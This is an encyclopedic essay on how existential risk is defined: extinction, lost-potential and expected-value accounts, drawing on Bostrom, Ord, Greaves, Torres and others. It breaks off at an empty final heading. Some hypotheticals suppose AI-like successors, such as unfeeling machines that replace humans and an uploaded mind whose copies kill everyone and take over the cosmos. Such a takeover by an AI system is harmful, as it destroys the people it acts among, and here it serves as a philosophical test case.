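# What counts as an existential risk: competing definitions and the disputed cases of lost potential, suffering, animals and aliens

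## What existential risk is and why its definition is disputed

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of humanity or some other event that would ruin its future about as thoroughly. People who study these risks worry about asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, badly designed artificial intelligence and tyrannies that nobody could ever overthrow. They usually use "humanity" to include both *Homo sapiens* and any intelligent, sentient successors, whether those successors evolved from humans or humans built them.

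Existential Risk Studies has research centres and a literature but no agreed definition of "existential risk". Nearly everyone in the field accepts early extinction as the standard case, but researchers disagree about disasters that leave people alive.

### The risk and the catastrophe

A risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens, and it can be real even if the catastrophe later turns out to have been impossible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", called the first atomic bomb test the first man-made one in *Existential Risks* (2002). Some people feared at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counted the test because the disaster had some probability given what was known then.

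The dispute over how to define existential risk is about which events count as existential catastrophes. People who agree on the probability of every event can still disagree about this. Better telescopes might settle how likely an asteroid strike is, but not whether the strike would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, takes it as fairly clear that an existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, and spends the whole paper on what makes an event one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start from the same premise and find existential catastrophe "harder than it first seems" to define.

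### The term and its neighbour

Bostrom wrote a first version of his paper in 2001, and the paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* the next year. He announced it in a short Foresight Institute notice, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, where he wrote of "what I call 'existential risks'", which is decent evidence that he coined the term.

The paper classifies risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope can be personal, local or global, and its intensity is either endurable or terminal. Victims can recover from an endurable disaster, while a terminal one kills or permanently cripples them. For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and genocide is a local, terminal disaster. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Endurable disasters can still be severe. Bostrom included a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years,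 since he reasoned that humanity could eventually recover from them.

Besides the grid, the paper gives a verbal definition of existential risk, as one that would annihilate intelligent life or permanently curtail its potential. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, pointed out that the paper therefore defines its term in more than one way. Some of the later confusion dates from this original paper. A 2008 version of the grid also changed the scope from "global" to "transgenerational", which includes every generation that could come to exist.

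People often use "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" interchangeably, but they shouldn't. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković used the latter loosely, for a risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They saw no need for a precise threshold but gave examples. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify, but one that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage does, even if some region escapes untouched. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's 2024 history of the field, collects several rival definitions, one of which requires the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population (some 800 million people today) or comparable damage.

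Neither threshold requires the damage to be permanent. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a global catastrophe, but humanity would recover from it. An existential catastrophe could also fall short of both 2008 thresholds. If the whole world peacefully adopted a deeply mistaken ideology and could never get rid of it, that could be an existential catastrophe even without a surge of deaths or an economic crash.

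### How the field changed

Myths about the end of the world are as old as writing, but in them humanity survives, on Earth or in an afterlife. The idea that humans could die out permanently from natural causes is recent. According to Beard and Torres, it could emerge only after Georges Cuvier showed that species such as the mammoth had gone extinct and Charles Darwin placed humans among the other animals. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only mechanism scientists agreed could kill everyone was the eventual running-down of the universe.

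In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". In the 1980s Carl Sagan and colleagues modelled nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sunlight that crops need. Most of this work studied one threat at a time, but Bostrom's paper treated the threats together and asked what the worst of them had in common. His answer was that they would destroy potential, and that the death toll was only one part of that loss. Beard and Torres date the field from that paper and divide what followed into three waves.

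Bostrom's own work started the first. It combined a utilitarian concern for the total amount of well-being in the universe with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Given those premises, humanity would also lose a great deal if it survived but stopped developing, so existential risk had to include more than extinction.

The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that grew after 2009 around the question of how to do the most good. Its members brought money, new institutes and longtermism, the view that shaping the far future matters most because most people who will ever live will live then. They had no prior commitment to transhumanism but kept the aim of maximising value. They also liked to reason in expected values, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition from this period measures a catastrophe by the expected value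 it destroys. A minority turned to s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

Researchers from disaster studies, earth science and public policy make up much of the third wave. They study how food supplies, ecosystems and institutions fail together. They don't share a single ethical theory, and their definitions are looser. Adrian Currie describes an existential risk as, at base, "a threat to some thing's existence", where the thing may be a species or a civilisation. Others in this group prefer to name the scenario, such as extinction or the collapse of civilisation, or to use the term "global catastrophic risk" instead.

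Beard and Torres took part in the history they describe. Torres contributed to the third wave, and the chapter discusses the limitations of the first two far more than those of the third. Beard and Torres also warn that the waves are not cohesive schools and that many scholars moved between them. Still, the chapter convincingly explains that the definitions differ because researchers in each period built what they cared about into the term.

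### Expected value

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose humanity will either flourish, which is worth 100 units, or go extinct at once, which is worth 0. If the chance of flourishing is 90%, the expected value of the future is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. If a crisis then cuts that chance to 30%, the expected value falls to 30, a loss of two thirds, although nobody has died yet and the good future is still possible.

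Sagan calculated that if humanity lasts another 10 million years on Earth, some 500 trillion people could be born. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 500 million lives in expectation. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues more generally that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

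Critics argue that if a minute shift in probability outweighs almost anything one could do for people now alive, that counts against the reasoning. A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging illustrates the same objection. A stranger claims the power to create immense happiness or suffering, and says he will use it well only if you do what he asks. You are nearly certain that he is lying, but if the promised stakes are high enough, complying has the higher expected value.

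This is a serious problem for anyone who acts on expected value alone, but a less serious one for a definition based on expected value. A person can measure how bad an event is by the expected value it destroys without committing to act on every tiny probability. Greaves also allows people who prefer a different decision theory to substitute their own measure.

### The lives that extinction prevents

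Those 500 million expected lives belong to people who do not exist and may never exist. Whether to count them is a question for population axiology, the theory of how good outcomes are when they differ in which people exist and how many.

On a total view, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Extinction is then bad both because it cuts lives short and because it prevents all future happy lives, and the second loss could be vastly larger. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called human extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view.

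A person-affecting view starts from the idea that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist cannot lose anything. Jan Narveson summarized this attitude by saying that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

If everyone alive freely decided to have no children and lived out a long, contented life, the outcome may be nearly as bad on the total view as an asteroid that kills everybody next year. On a simple person-affecting view, it is hard to name a victim. Greaves says only that it is less clear what person-affecting views imply about extinction. She adds that one can think extinction enormously bad without holding the total view, for reasons unrelated to sums of welfare.

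Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher whom Beard and Torres place in the third wave, distinguishes Going Extinct from Being Extinct. She thinks extinction would be bad because of the harm to people living through it, not because of the future lost afterwards. On her view, a disaster that kills everyone is therefore only slightly worse than one that kills most people, whereas on the total view it can be far worse.

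This disagreement affects the definitions, because several of them use extinction as a yardstick and count any event that is about as bad. Greaves concedes that the yardstick picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad. Even Bostrom's 2002 paper contains a similar assumption. He wrote that if it were better not to exist, humanity's choosing to die out should not count as an existential disaster.

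### Three families and one dictatorship

Under an extinction definition, an existential catastrophe is the end of humanity well before the physical limits on survival would force it. Under a lost-potential definition, the kind that Bostrom and Toby Ord have made standard, it is any event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could still achieve, with extinction as the clearest example. Under an expected-value definition, it is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

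Suppose a regime takes over the whole world without killing anyone. Its surveillance makes revolt impossible, most people live in fear and poverty, and this lasts for as long as there are people. The extinction definition doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe, but the lost-potential definition says one occurred when the regime became permanent. The expected-value definition also counts it as one if these lives are worth much less than the ones people would otherwise have led.

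Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a version in which the regime lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. Under the extinction definition, the catastrophe is the eruption, which seems wrong because the takeover did most of the damage. They also consider a regime that leaves a slight hope of escape. In that case even the two broader definitions can give different results, because most of the expected value has gone but it is unclear whether the loss of potential is permanent.

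What people count as an existential catastrophe also depends on their moral views. Greaves observes that someone who thinks extinction is no great loss may still count a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. For that person, the extinction definition is wrong to include extinction and to leave out the takeover.

### What hangs on the choice

The choice of definition first affects which risks get priority. A funder who defines existential risk as human extinction will focus on asteroids and on pandemics that leave no survivors, and will leave the risk of a permanent surveillance state to others. A funder who defines it as the loss of humanity's potential has to care about both kinds of risk. Kuhlemann wants the field to look at topsoil erosion, freshwater scarcity and mass unemployment, slow dangers that she calls "unsexy" and that are likely to do great harm well short of extinction.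 These can look minor compared with the loss of trillions of future lives, but they look much bigger to someone who counts the harm to people alive at the time.

The choice of definition also determines whether two people who quote a probability are talking about the same event. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years, an estimate that got a lot of attention but that Beard and Torres consider of little scientific value. Bostrom cites a 2008 poll of experts whose median estimate for human extinction this century was 19%, and a figure of 9.5% a century implied by the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change.

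The two extinction figures conflict, but someone could accept both Rees's figure and the poll's by attributing the remaining 31 points to collapses that leave survivors. None of that 31% would be existential risk under an extinction definition. A lost-potential definition would count only the part from which civilisation never recovers, and neither figure shows how large that part is.

Some writers propose alternatives to a more precise definition. Linch (2021), in *How would you define "existential risk?"*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Bostrom's wording "more than a bit vague" and asked for replacements. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the yes-or-no label is itself the mistake, and that people should talk directly about how much expected value an event would destroy. That would be cleaner, but everyone would have to settle what is valuable first. Cotton-Barratt and Ord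 make a more modest suggestion. They point out that the definitions agree most of the time, and that a speaker who means extinction can just say "extinction risk".

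## Existential risk as human extinction

The simplest definition counts only extinction as an existential catastrophe. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's wording, an existential catastrophe is "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". They like this definition because extinction is a natural and easily understood dividing line, though they go on to propose a different one.

Defining existential risk as human extinction also requires no value judgement. Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, such as "desirable" or "worse", and she finds that extinction definitions are the only existing ones that qualify. People with very different ethical views can still agree on whether anyone is left alive. A descriptive definition may also be easier to use in scientific settings that discourage talk of values. Greaves isn't convinced that this matters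 much, because she thinks we can use ethics to pick out the worrying scenarios and scientists can then study each one in neutral terms.

### Repairing the definition

Greaves starts with an even simpler definition, on which an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. She then revises this definition to fix its flaws.

One problem with this definition is that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does. The stars will burn out, and the universe will then have too little usable energy for anything to live. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that the only alternative to extinction is therefore later extinction. Greaves counts only premature extinction. If humanity lasted as long as thermodynamics permits, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to a decision. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's wording lacks this qualification,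 so read literally it covers even the death of humanity's last descendants when usable energy runs out.

"Premature" is vague, and Greaves doesn't set a cut-off. Extinction in the next century or two would clearly be premature, but strictly, so would extinction a thousand years before an immensely distant deadline.

Defining existential risk as human extinction also wrongly focuses on the species. Greaves thinks human extinction would be a much greater loss than the extinction of other species, because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and because their intelligence has let them raise their numbers and living standards and might one day let them settle other planets. Neither trait depends on belonging to *Homo sapiens*. If people slowly evolved into a different species, or if genetically enhanced descendants or artificial minds replaced them, that need not be a catastrophe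 from an impartial point of view, provided the successors were also intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad).

Changing "the human species" to "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" would introduce a new mistake. Suppose Earth became uninhabitable after people had built equally good settlements on other planets. Nobody would remain on Earth, but where people live has no moral importance in itself. The definition should follow life that began on Earth, wherever it goes. (An unrelated alien civilisation would not count towards its survival.)

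Greaves settles on defining an existential catastrophe as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". "Intelligent" here has to mean about as intelligent as humans, because otherwise the survival of chimpanzees would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Which successors count

Writers disagree about which successors to humanity count. In 2013, Bostrom used the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", which mentions intelligence but not sentience. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord extends "humanity" to any new moral agents (beings that can respond to moral reasons) that humans give rise to. Greaves requires both intelligence and sentience.

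Suppose machines replace humans within a few decades. They run factories, prove theorems and build telescopes, but feel nothing. Intelligent life has arguably survived in Bostrom's sense, although the second half of his definition, about lost potential, might still cover the case. The answer under Ord's definition depends on whether something without feelings can respond to moral reasons. This is extinction under Greaves's definition, which seems right, since nobody is left for whom the future could go well.

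Greaves says that if the unfeeling machines went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives, the takeover need not be an existential catastrophe. Yet her extinction definition appears to count it as one, because the intelligent, sentient life that existed did die out early. Requiring extinction to be permanent could avoid this result by treating the takeover as an interruption, but then nobody could tell, on the day the last human died, whether an extinction had happened. Her more basic aim is for large numbers of beings to live well throughout the long future, and the extinction definition is an imperfect stand-in for that.

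Torres, writing in Salon (2023), distinguishes outcomes that people often lump together as "extinction". In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. In final extinction, it also leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it leaves successors that lack some important attribute. If unfeeling machines replaced humanity, the extinction would be terminal but not final, and it would also be normative for anyone who considers feeling essential.

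Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, objects that under the broad sense of "humanity", every member of *Homo sapiens* could disappear, perhaps soon, without this counting as human extinction. Two people can both say they oppose extinction when one wants to preserve the species and the other would welcome its replacement. Some philosophers would welcome replacement. Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that if artificial minds would live much better lives than people, humans should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to free up resources for them.

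Torres calls such views pro-extinctionist, which is fair if "human" means *Homo sapiens*. But one can accept the broad definition without accepting Shiller's conclusion. Greaves claims only that replacement need not be a catastrophe. A takeover that killed eight billion people could be monstrous even if it didn't end humanity in her sense.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, wants a narrower concept, on which humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason, and a disaster that leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. *Homo sapiens* survives in both cases, but she judges that humanity has ended. She says the same if conscious uploads (minds transferred from brains to computers) replace all humans, however well the uploads live.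 Her reason is that people feel kinship with their own kind, and it may matter to them that humans are the ones who reason and make art, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos.

This explains why many people would mind being replaced, but it gives weaker support to her conclusion that a world of flourishing uploads would be no better than human extinction. Her definition also loses the main advantage of the simple one. If everyone alive were wretched, humanity would have ended in her sense, so billions of people could survive the "extinction", and no one could say it had happened without first judging whether they were flourishing.

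### Disasters that leave survivors

It seems better to keep the ordinary meaning of "extinction" and admit that defining existential risk as extinction leaves out outcomes that people fear just as much. This omission is the main objection to the definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the objection with Example A, in which a regime rules the world for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone.

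The eruption ends humanity, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to call the takeover the catastrophe. Preventing the eruption would only have prolonged the regime, whereas preventing the takeover would have spared people thousands of years of tyranny and might have left them better able to survive the ash. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that once the regime had locked itself in, it was "only a matter of time" before something wiped people out.

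A defender of the simple definition could answer that it covers any event that causes extinction, and that the takeover helped to cause it. That might work for Example A, if the regime left people unable to cope. It doesn't work if the regime lasts until the universe can no longer support life, because then humanity doesn't die out early.

Greaves adds cases without a dictator. A nuclear war or pandemic could leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. Extreme climate change could permanently lower the Earth's carrying capacity, the number of people it can support at one time, without making extinction happen any sooner.

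*Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener, 2021) describes a possible future in which 10 billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years and each lives to 100, which makes 100 million billion lives. If the Earth's carrying capacity were only 100 million people throughout, 99% of those lives would never happen. Defining existential risk as human extinction excludes this loss, because humanity would last just as long, but includes an extinction halfway through the billion years, which would prevent only half of the lives.

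In these cases, according to Greaves, the size or welfare of the future population generally falls so far that total welfare is massively lower. She has some sympathy with the objection that "existential" is a strange word for disasters that don't end anyone's existence, but she replies that this is only a reason to pick another word, and people would still need a definition of the broader concept.

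### Whether early extinction would be so bad

An opposite objection is that premature extinction may not be enormously bad. Some people even defend extinction because humans harm animals, but doubts more often come from person-affecting views.

Derek Parfit set out the disagreement in 1984 by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Torres reports that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all future people from existing.

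Parfit's opponents can point out that extinction is inevitable. Lenman (2002) argued in *On becoming extinct* that some generation has to be the last, so from an impersonal standpoint it makes no obvious difference when that happens. Handfield agrees that people have every reason to spare others the famine and war that could accompany extinction, but notes that this reason doesn't depend on how long the species lasts.

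Extinction can still harm people on person-affecting views. Lenman compared learning that one belongs to the last generation with learning that one cannot have children. Many of the projects people care about need successors, so an early end would make the last people's lives go worse. Handfield thinks this is the strongest reason to prolong the species. He argues that delaying extinction benefits the people who would otherwise have been last and makes nobody worse off, because the new last generation would not otherwise have existed. There is therefore always some person-affecting reason to delay. But this loss falls on only a few generations, so it is far smaller than the loss on a total view, which counts trillions of missing lives.

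Other philosophers reply that survival matters for reasons that have little to do with adding up welfare. Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that some of the strongest reasons come from what people already value and want to preserve, and do not depend on a duty to promote the good. Jonathan Bennett thought that extinction any time soon would leave important business unfinished, and *Unfinished Business* develops this idea as an alternative to counting lost welfare. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even if everyone freely decided to have no children, which seems to wrong nobody, they would wrong earlier people who made sacrifices for posterity by making those sacrifices less worthwhile.

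Riedener takes his reasons from Thomas Aquinas. On this view, humans have a natural purpose, which includes raising offspring, and by causing their own extinction they would collectively and irreversibly fail to fulfil it. They would be guilty of pride, for overestimating their control over their technology and taking a decision about life and death that belongs to God. They would also destroy the most valuable part of the physical creation, the only part made in God's image. Riedener thinks versions of these arguments can appeal to non-Christians. He applies them only to extinction that humans cause themselves and in which no other intelligence replaces them, and the argument about pride, at least, could hardly apply to extinction caused by an asteroid.

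These replies show that someone can reject the total view and still have strong reasons to prevent extinction. Most of them do not show how bad extinction would be compared with other disasters, and anyone who uses extinction as a yardstick needs that comparison. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against views that give humanity's existence a value beyond the welfare of future lives. Fanciullo grants that such views look more plausible at first but concludes that the welfare-based account is better.

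### Saying "extinction risk"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer "extinction risk" where it fits because everyone understands it, whereas "existential risk" is jargon. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, also distinguishes the two terms but treats them as closely related.

"Human extinction" is the plainer phrase, but it is still ambiguous in the way Torres describes, so a speaker should say whether it means the end of *Homo sapiens* alone or of its successors as well. An estimate of its probability could be much higher if it counts people gradually turning themselves into another species.

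## Existential risk as the loss of humanity's potential

According to Greaves, most of the literature defines an existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, which includes the permanent dictatorships and ruined civilisations that an extinction definition leaves out. But applying this definition requires knowing what "potential" means and how much of it must be lost, and neither Bostrom nor Ord fully settles either question.

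### The wording

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he defined it as a risk that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or the drastic, permanent loss of "its potential for desirable future development". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction.

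Bostrom added the words "premature" and "desirable" to the definition. "Premature" excludes the extinction that physics will eventually make unavoidable. In 2002 he had used "desirable" only to describe one class of disaster, but in 2013 he put it in the definition itself. A civilisation that can still grow and build, but only towards something horrible, therefore clearly counts as having lost its potential.

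Greaves treats the 2013 and 2020 definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't mention extinction because it would be redundant, and he uses "humanity" in the broad sense. He doesn't mention permanence either, but Greaves points out that his discussion requires it. Ord thinks of potential as the set of all futures still open to humanity, including those that depend on technology nobody has invented yet, so choices can close futures off but can't open new ones. The set is enormous because, as Ord writes in the opening pages of *The Precipice*, humanity could have hundreds of millions of years on a habitable Earth and trillions if it learns to live among the stars.

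Torres objected in 2015 that no fact could settle what "potential" means. A transhumanist will say that humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, with ever more knowledge and economic growth. An anarcho-primitivist might say that life reaches its full potential only when people return to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness rather than economic output.

Torres is right, but other definitions have the same problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" in their definition means whatever people care about, and that "desirable" had the same role in Bostrom's. Anyone who wants to include more than extinction has to say what would make the future good, including whether the good of animals counts.

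### What "terminal" covers

Bostrom's grid of scope and intensity already relies on the idea of potential. He classes a harm as terminal if it kills its victims or permanently leaves them unable to live the sort of life they aspire to. For one person that could be severe brain damage or a life sentence, and for a people it could be permanent enslavement. An existential catastrophe is a terminal harm to humanity as a whole.

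Torres complained that this is an odd use of "terminal", which normally means that something ends. Bostrom's 2008 version of the grid explained the word as "causing death or permanently and drastically reducing quality of life", so people can survive a "terminal" disaster. Torres noted that without this stipulation the grid would contradict the verbal definition, which includes some disasters that people survive.

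This is mostly a complaint about a word, and Bostrom could have picked a better one. But the 2008 explanation also changes what counts as an existential risk. If humanity stayed forever at today's standard of living when it could have done far better, its potential would be curtailed, yet nobody's quality of life would be lower than it is now. The verbal definition covers this case, but it is doubtful whether the 2008 grid does.

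Torres found a second fault in Bostrom's later grid, which added "transgenerational" as a step above "global". The lower steps describe how widely a harm spreads, while the new one describes how long it lasts, and the two can vary separately. Ageing kills everybody everywhere, but the species carries on. A harmful mutation in one person's sperm or egg cells starts with a single victim but can be passed to descendants for ever. Torres therefore proposed that an existential risk must meet three separate criteria by being global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity.

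*Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of *Calamity Theory*, a book of critiques of the field, describes Bostrom's standard as "incredibly and unnecessarily high" because it classes disasters that cause mass suffering without extinction as merely endurable. That is true of disasters from which humanity recovers, but mass suffering that permanently ruined humanity's prospects would count as terminal.

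### The kinds of catastrophe

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction caused by an accident or a deliberate act.

In a crunch, people survive but never develop into posthumans, beings with far greater capacities than humans have now. Civilisation might collapse after using up the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to reach, leaving survivors too little to rebuild with. A world government might halt progress and use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. The technology needed to become posthuman might also prove too difficult to develop.

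A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable. In Bostrom's example, someone's mind is copied into a computer and improves itself so quickly that it can stop anyone else from following. The whole future would then reflect the wishes of one egoist.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things that people value. Digital minds could reproduce almost instantly, so they could evolve very fast. Those that spent some resources on "hobbies" would grow more slowly than those that spent everything on growth, and might die out. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had and only their share of the total would shrink. Bostrom thought this could count as a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost.

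Bostrom acknowledged that measuring everything against posthumanity has some odd results. A humanity that never developed advanced technology would by definition have suffered a crunch, so without technology there is no chance of avoiding existential disaster. He also left open whether "desirable" should give special weight to people now alive. If it does, even a smooth arrival at posthumanity eighty years from now could be a shriek, because almost all of those people would be dead by then.

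His 2013 paper replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, which is roughly the point where a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. The classes became:

- **human extinction**, before humanity reaches technological maturity;
- **permanent stagnation**, where humanity survives but never gets there, because it collapses for good, levels off or keeps collapsing;
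- **flawed realisation**, where it gets there in some hopelessly defective way that nobody can put right;
- **subsequent ruination**, where it gets there with good prospects and later ruins them.

On this account, extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, whereas Greaves's extinction definition gives "premature" no definite meaning. If a mature civilisation destroyed itself in a war, that would count as subsequent ruination instead.

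Ord uses fewer classes and sorts them by what becomes locked in. There could be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). The schemes mostly line up, but not everywhere:

| What happens | 2002 class | 2013 class | Ord's class |
|---|---|---|---|
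| An engineered virus kills everyone next year | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Civilisation collapses and never returns | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| A world government stops all progress for ever | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| A technologically mature regime permits only a sliver of the good things possible | Shriek | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
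| A mature civilisation starts well, then competition slowly destroys everything it valued | Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Dystopia, or extinction if nobody is left |

Bostrom sorts mainly by how far development gets, while Ord sorts by the kind of world that remains. That is why a collapsed civilisation and a frozen one share a class in Bostrom's schemes but not in Ord's. (Whether a frozen but comfortable world should be on the list at all is disputed, as is the charge that the whole approach is utopian.)

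Torres described a case that a lost-potential definition seems to miss. Engineers upload the mind of a religious extremist. It makes copies of itself, which become far more intelligent than people, kill everyone, settle the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, at least by transhumanist standards, fulfilled its potential. So no existential catastrophe has occurred on Bostrom's wording, even though the copies have killed all of humanity. Torres called this "the Problem of Bad Extinction".

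As a remedy, Torres tentatively suggested that the definition should cover threats to the current population or any future one "that we care about". This gives the expected answer for most people, but it makes the answer depend on who is speaking, since someone fond of the uploads would get a different one.

### What potential could be

Ord says he deliberately doesn't define how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. In an endnote, he describes two approaches. One uses the value of the best future still open, and the other uses the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. He leaves the choice between them to future work. In 2023, Greaves considered both approaches, along with ordinary expected value.

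If potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, it can fall but never rise, because a future that was impossible yesterday can't become possible today. An existential catastrophe is then anything that drastically lowers that value. This definition of potential is close to what people ordinarily mean by the word, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate probabilities.

Greaves's first objection is that almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. If you skip a party where you would have met the love of your life, you might still meet them some other way. Even if humanity goes extinct, there is in principle a minuscule chance that a random quantum fluctuation would recreate everyone exactly. So if destroying potential means making it strictly impossible to fulfil, not even extinction destroys humanity's potential, and the definition excludes its own standard case.

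Greaves argues that counting only realistic possibilities brings probabilities back in, because a possibility is realistic if it is probable enough.

Her second objection is a story she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. If they do, the best possible future is about as good as it was before the takeover, so humanity has lost hardly any potential. Yet it would be very strange to say that no existential catastrophe had occurred just because of that 1%.

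Adding a cut-off to the first reading doesn't fix it. If only futures with at least, say, a 5% chance count, the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe, but a regime with a 6% chance of escape is not, even though it is almost as bad. Any other cut-off has the same problem. Ord also can't have meant the first reading strictly, because he counts collapses that leave "some remote chance of recovery" as existential catastrophes. On the first reading, a remote chance would preserve nearly all of humanity's potential.

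Greaves concludes that an event that moves a lot of probability from very good futures to very bad ones must sometimes count as an existential catastrophe for that reason alone. The natural way to capture this is to treat potential as expected value. The 1% chance then counts, but only a little, and the next section gives the calculation.

Equating potential with expected value stretches the word "potential". A gifted child at a terrible school has great potential but poor prospects, and expected value measures something more like prospects. If humanity were very likely to waste its chances, the expected value of its future could be low even though its potential, in the everyday sense, was still huge.

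The third reading is meant to preserve that everyday sense. It defines potential as the expected value of the future if humanity takes the best possible course of action. The chance of a disaster that even the wisest civilisation couldn't stop still lowers this value, but the chance that humanity will act foolishly or wickedly does not.

Greaves rejects this reading because it assumes that humanity will act as well as it can, when much of what people worry about is human folly and wickedness. For example, the assumption rules out a permanent global dictatorship.

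The same problem arises after the takeover. The dictators are human too, and the best thing they could do is dismantle the regime immediately. So if "humanity" includes them, humanity under the regime has lost little or no potential on this reading. A collapse that had used up all the accessible fuel might still count, since good behaviour can't replace the fuel. The third reading would then cover many of Ord's unrecoverable collapses but leave out many of his unrecoverable dystopias. A defender could hold the dictators' choices fixed and assume the best only of everyone else, but would then have to explain whose bad choices count as part of the situation.

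These objections seem decisive against the first and third readings as they stand. Greaves sees nothing wrong in principle with talking about potential, but she thinks the best interpretation of it is equivalent to expected value, so she would rather use "expected value" in the official definition.

### How much has to go

Bostrom requires the destruction to be "drastic" and gives no figure. Ord says he leaves the thresholds vague, and adds that after an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A disaster that destroyed 60% of humanity's potential would meet the first of Ord's conditions but not the second, because quite a lot would remain.

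Michael Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis in 2020, noticed a different problem, which is that "destruction" could mean complete destruction, and that would exclude cases Ord wants to include. Aird proposed defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's long-term potential. One commenter replied that the change wasn't worth adding four words to Ord's short definition.

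The extra words help with the 60% case, which clearly falls short of "the vast majority". Aird would call it a non-existential trajectory change, but stresses that "non-existential" doesn't mean "not important". Losing 60% of a future containing trillions of lives would still be worse than any disaster in history. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, goes further and treats improving the futures in which humanity survives as a priority in its own right.

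With a threshold, whether something counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how one divides up events. Suppose three disasters each destroy 60% of the remaining potential, leaving 40% of the original, then 16%, then about 6%. None of them destroys the vast majority of the potential left when it struck, but together they destroy about 94% of the original. Aird could call the whole sequence an existential catastrophe, since he doesn't think one has to be a single discrete event. But people trying to prevent only existential catastrophes might ignore each disaster as it came.

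The fraction of potential lost matters here, rather than the absolute amount. The expansion of the universe carries entire galaxies beyond humanity's reach every year, but Ord puts the annual loss at about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. At that rate, a century's delay would lose one part in 50 million, and he concludes that there is no need for a desperate rush into space.

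### What permanence adds

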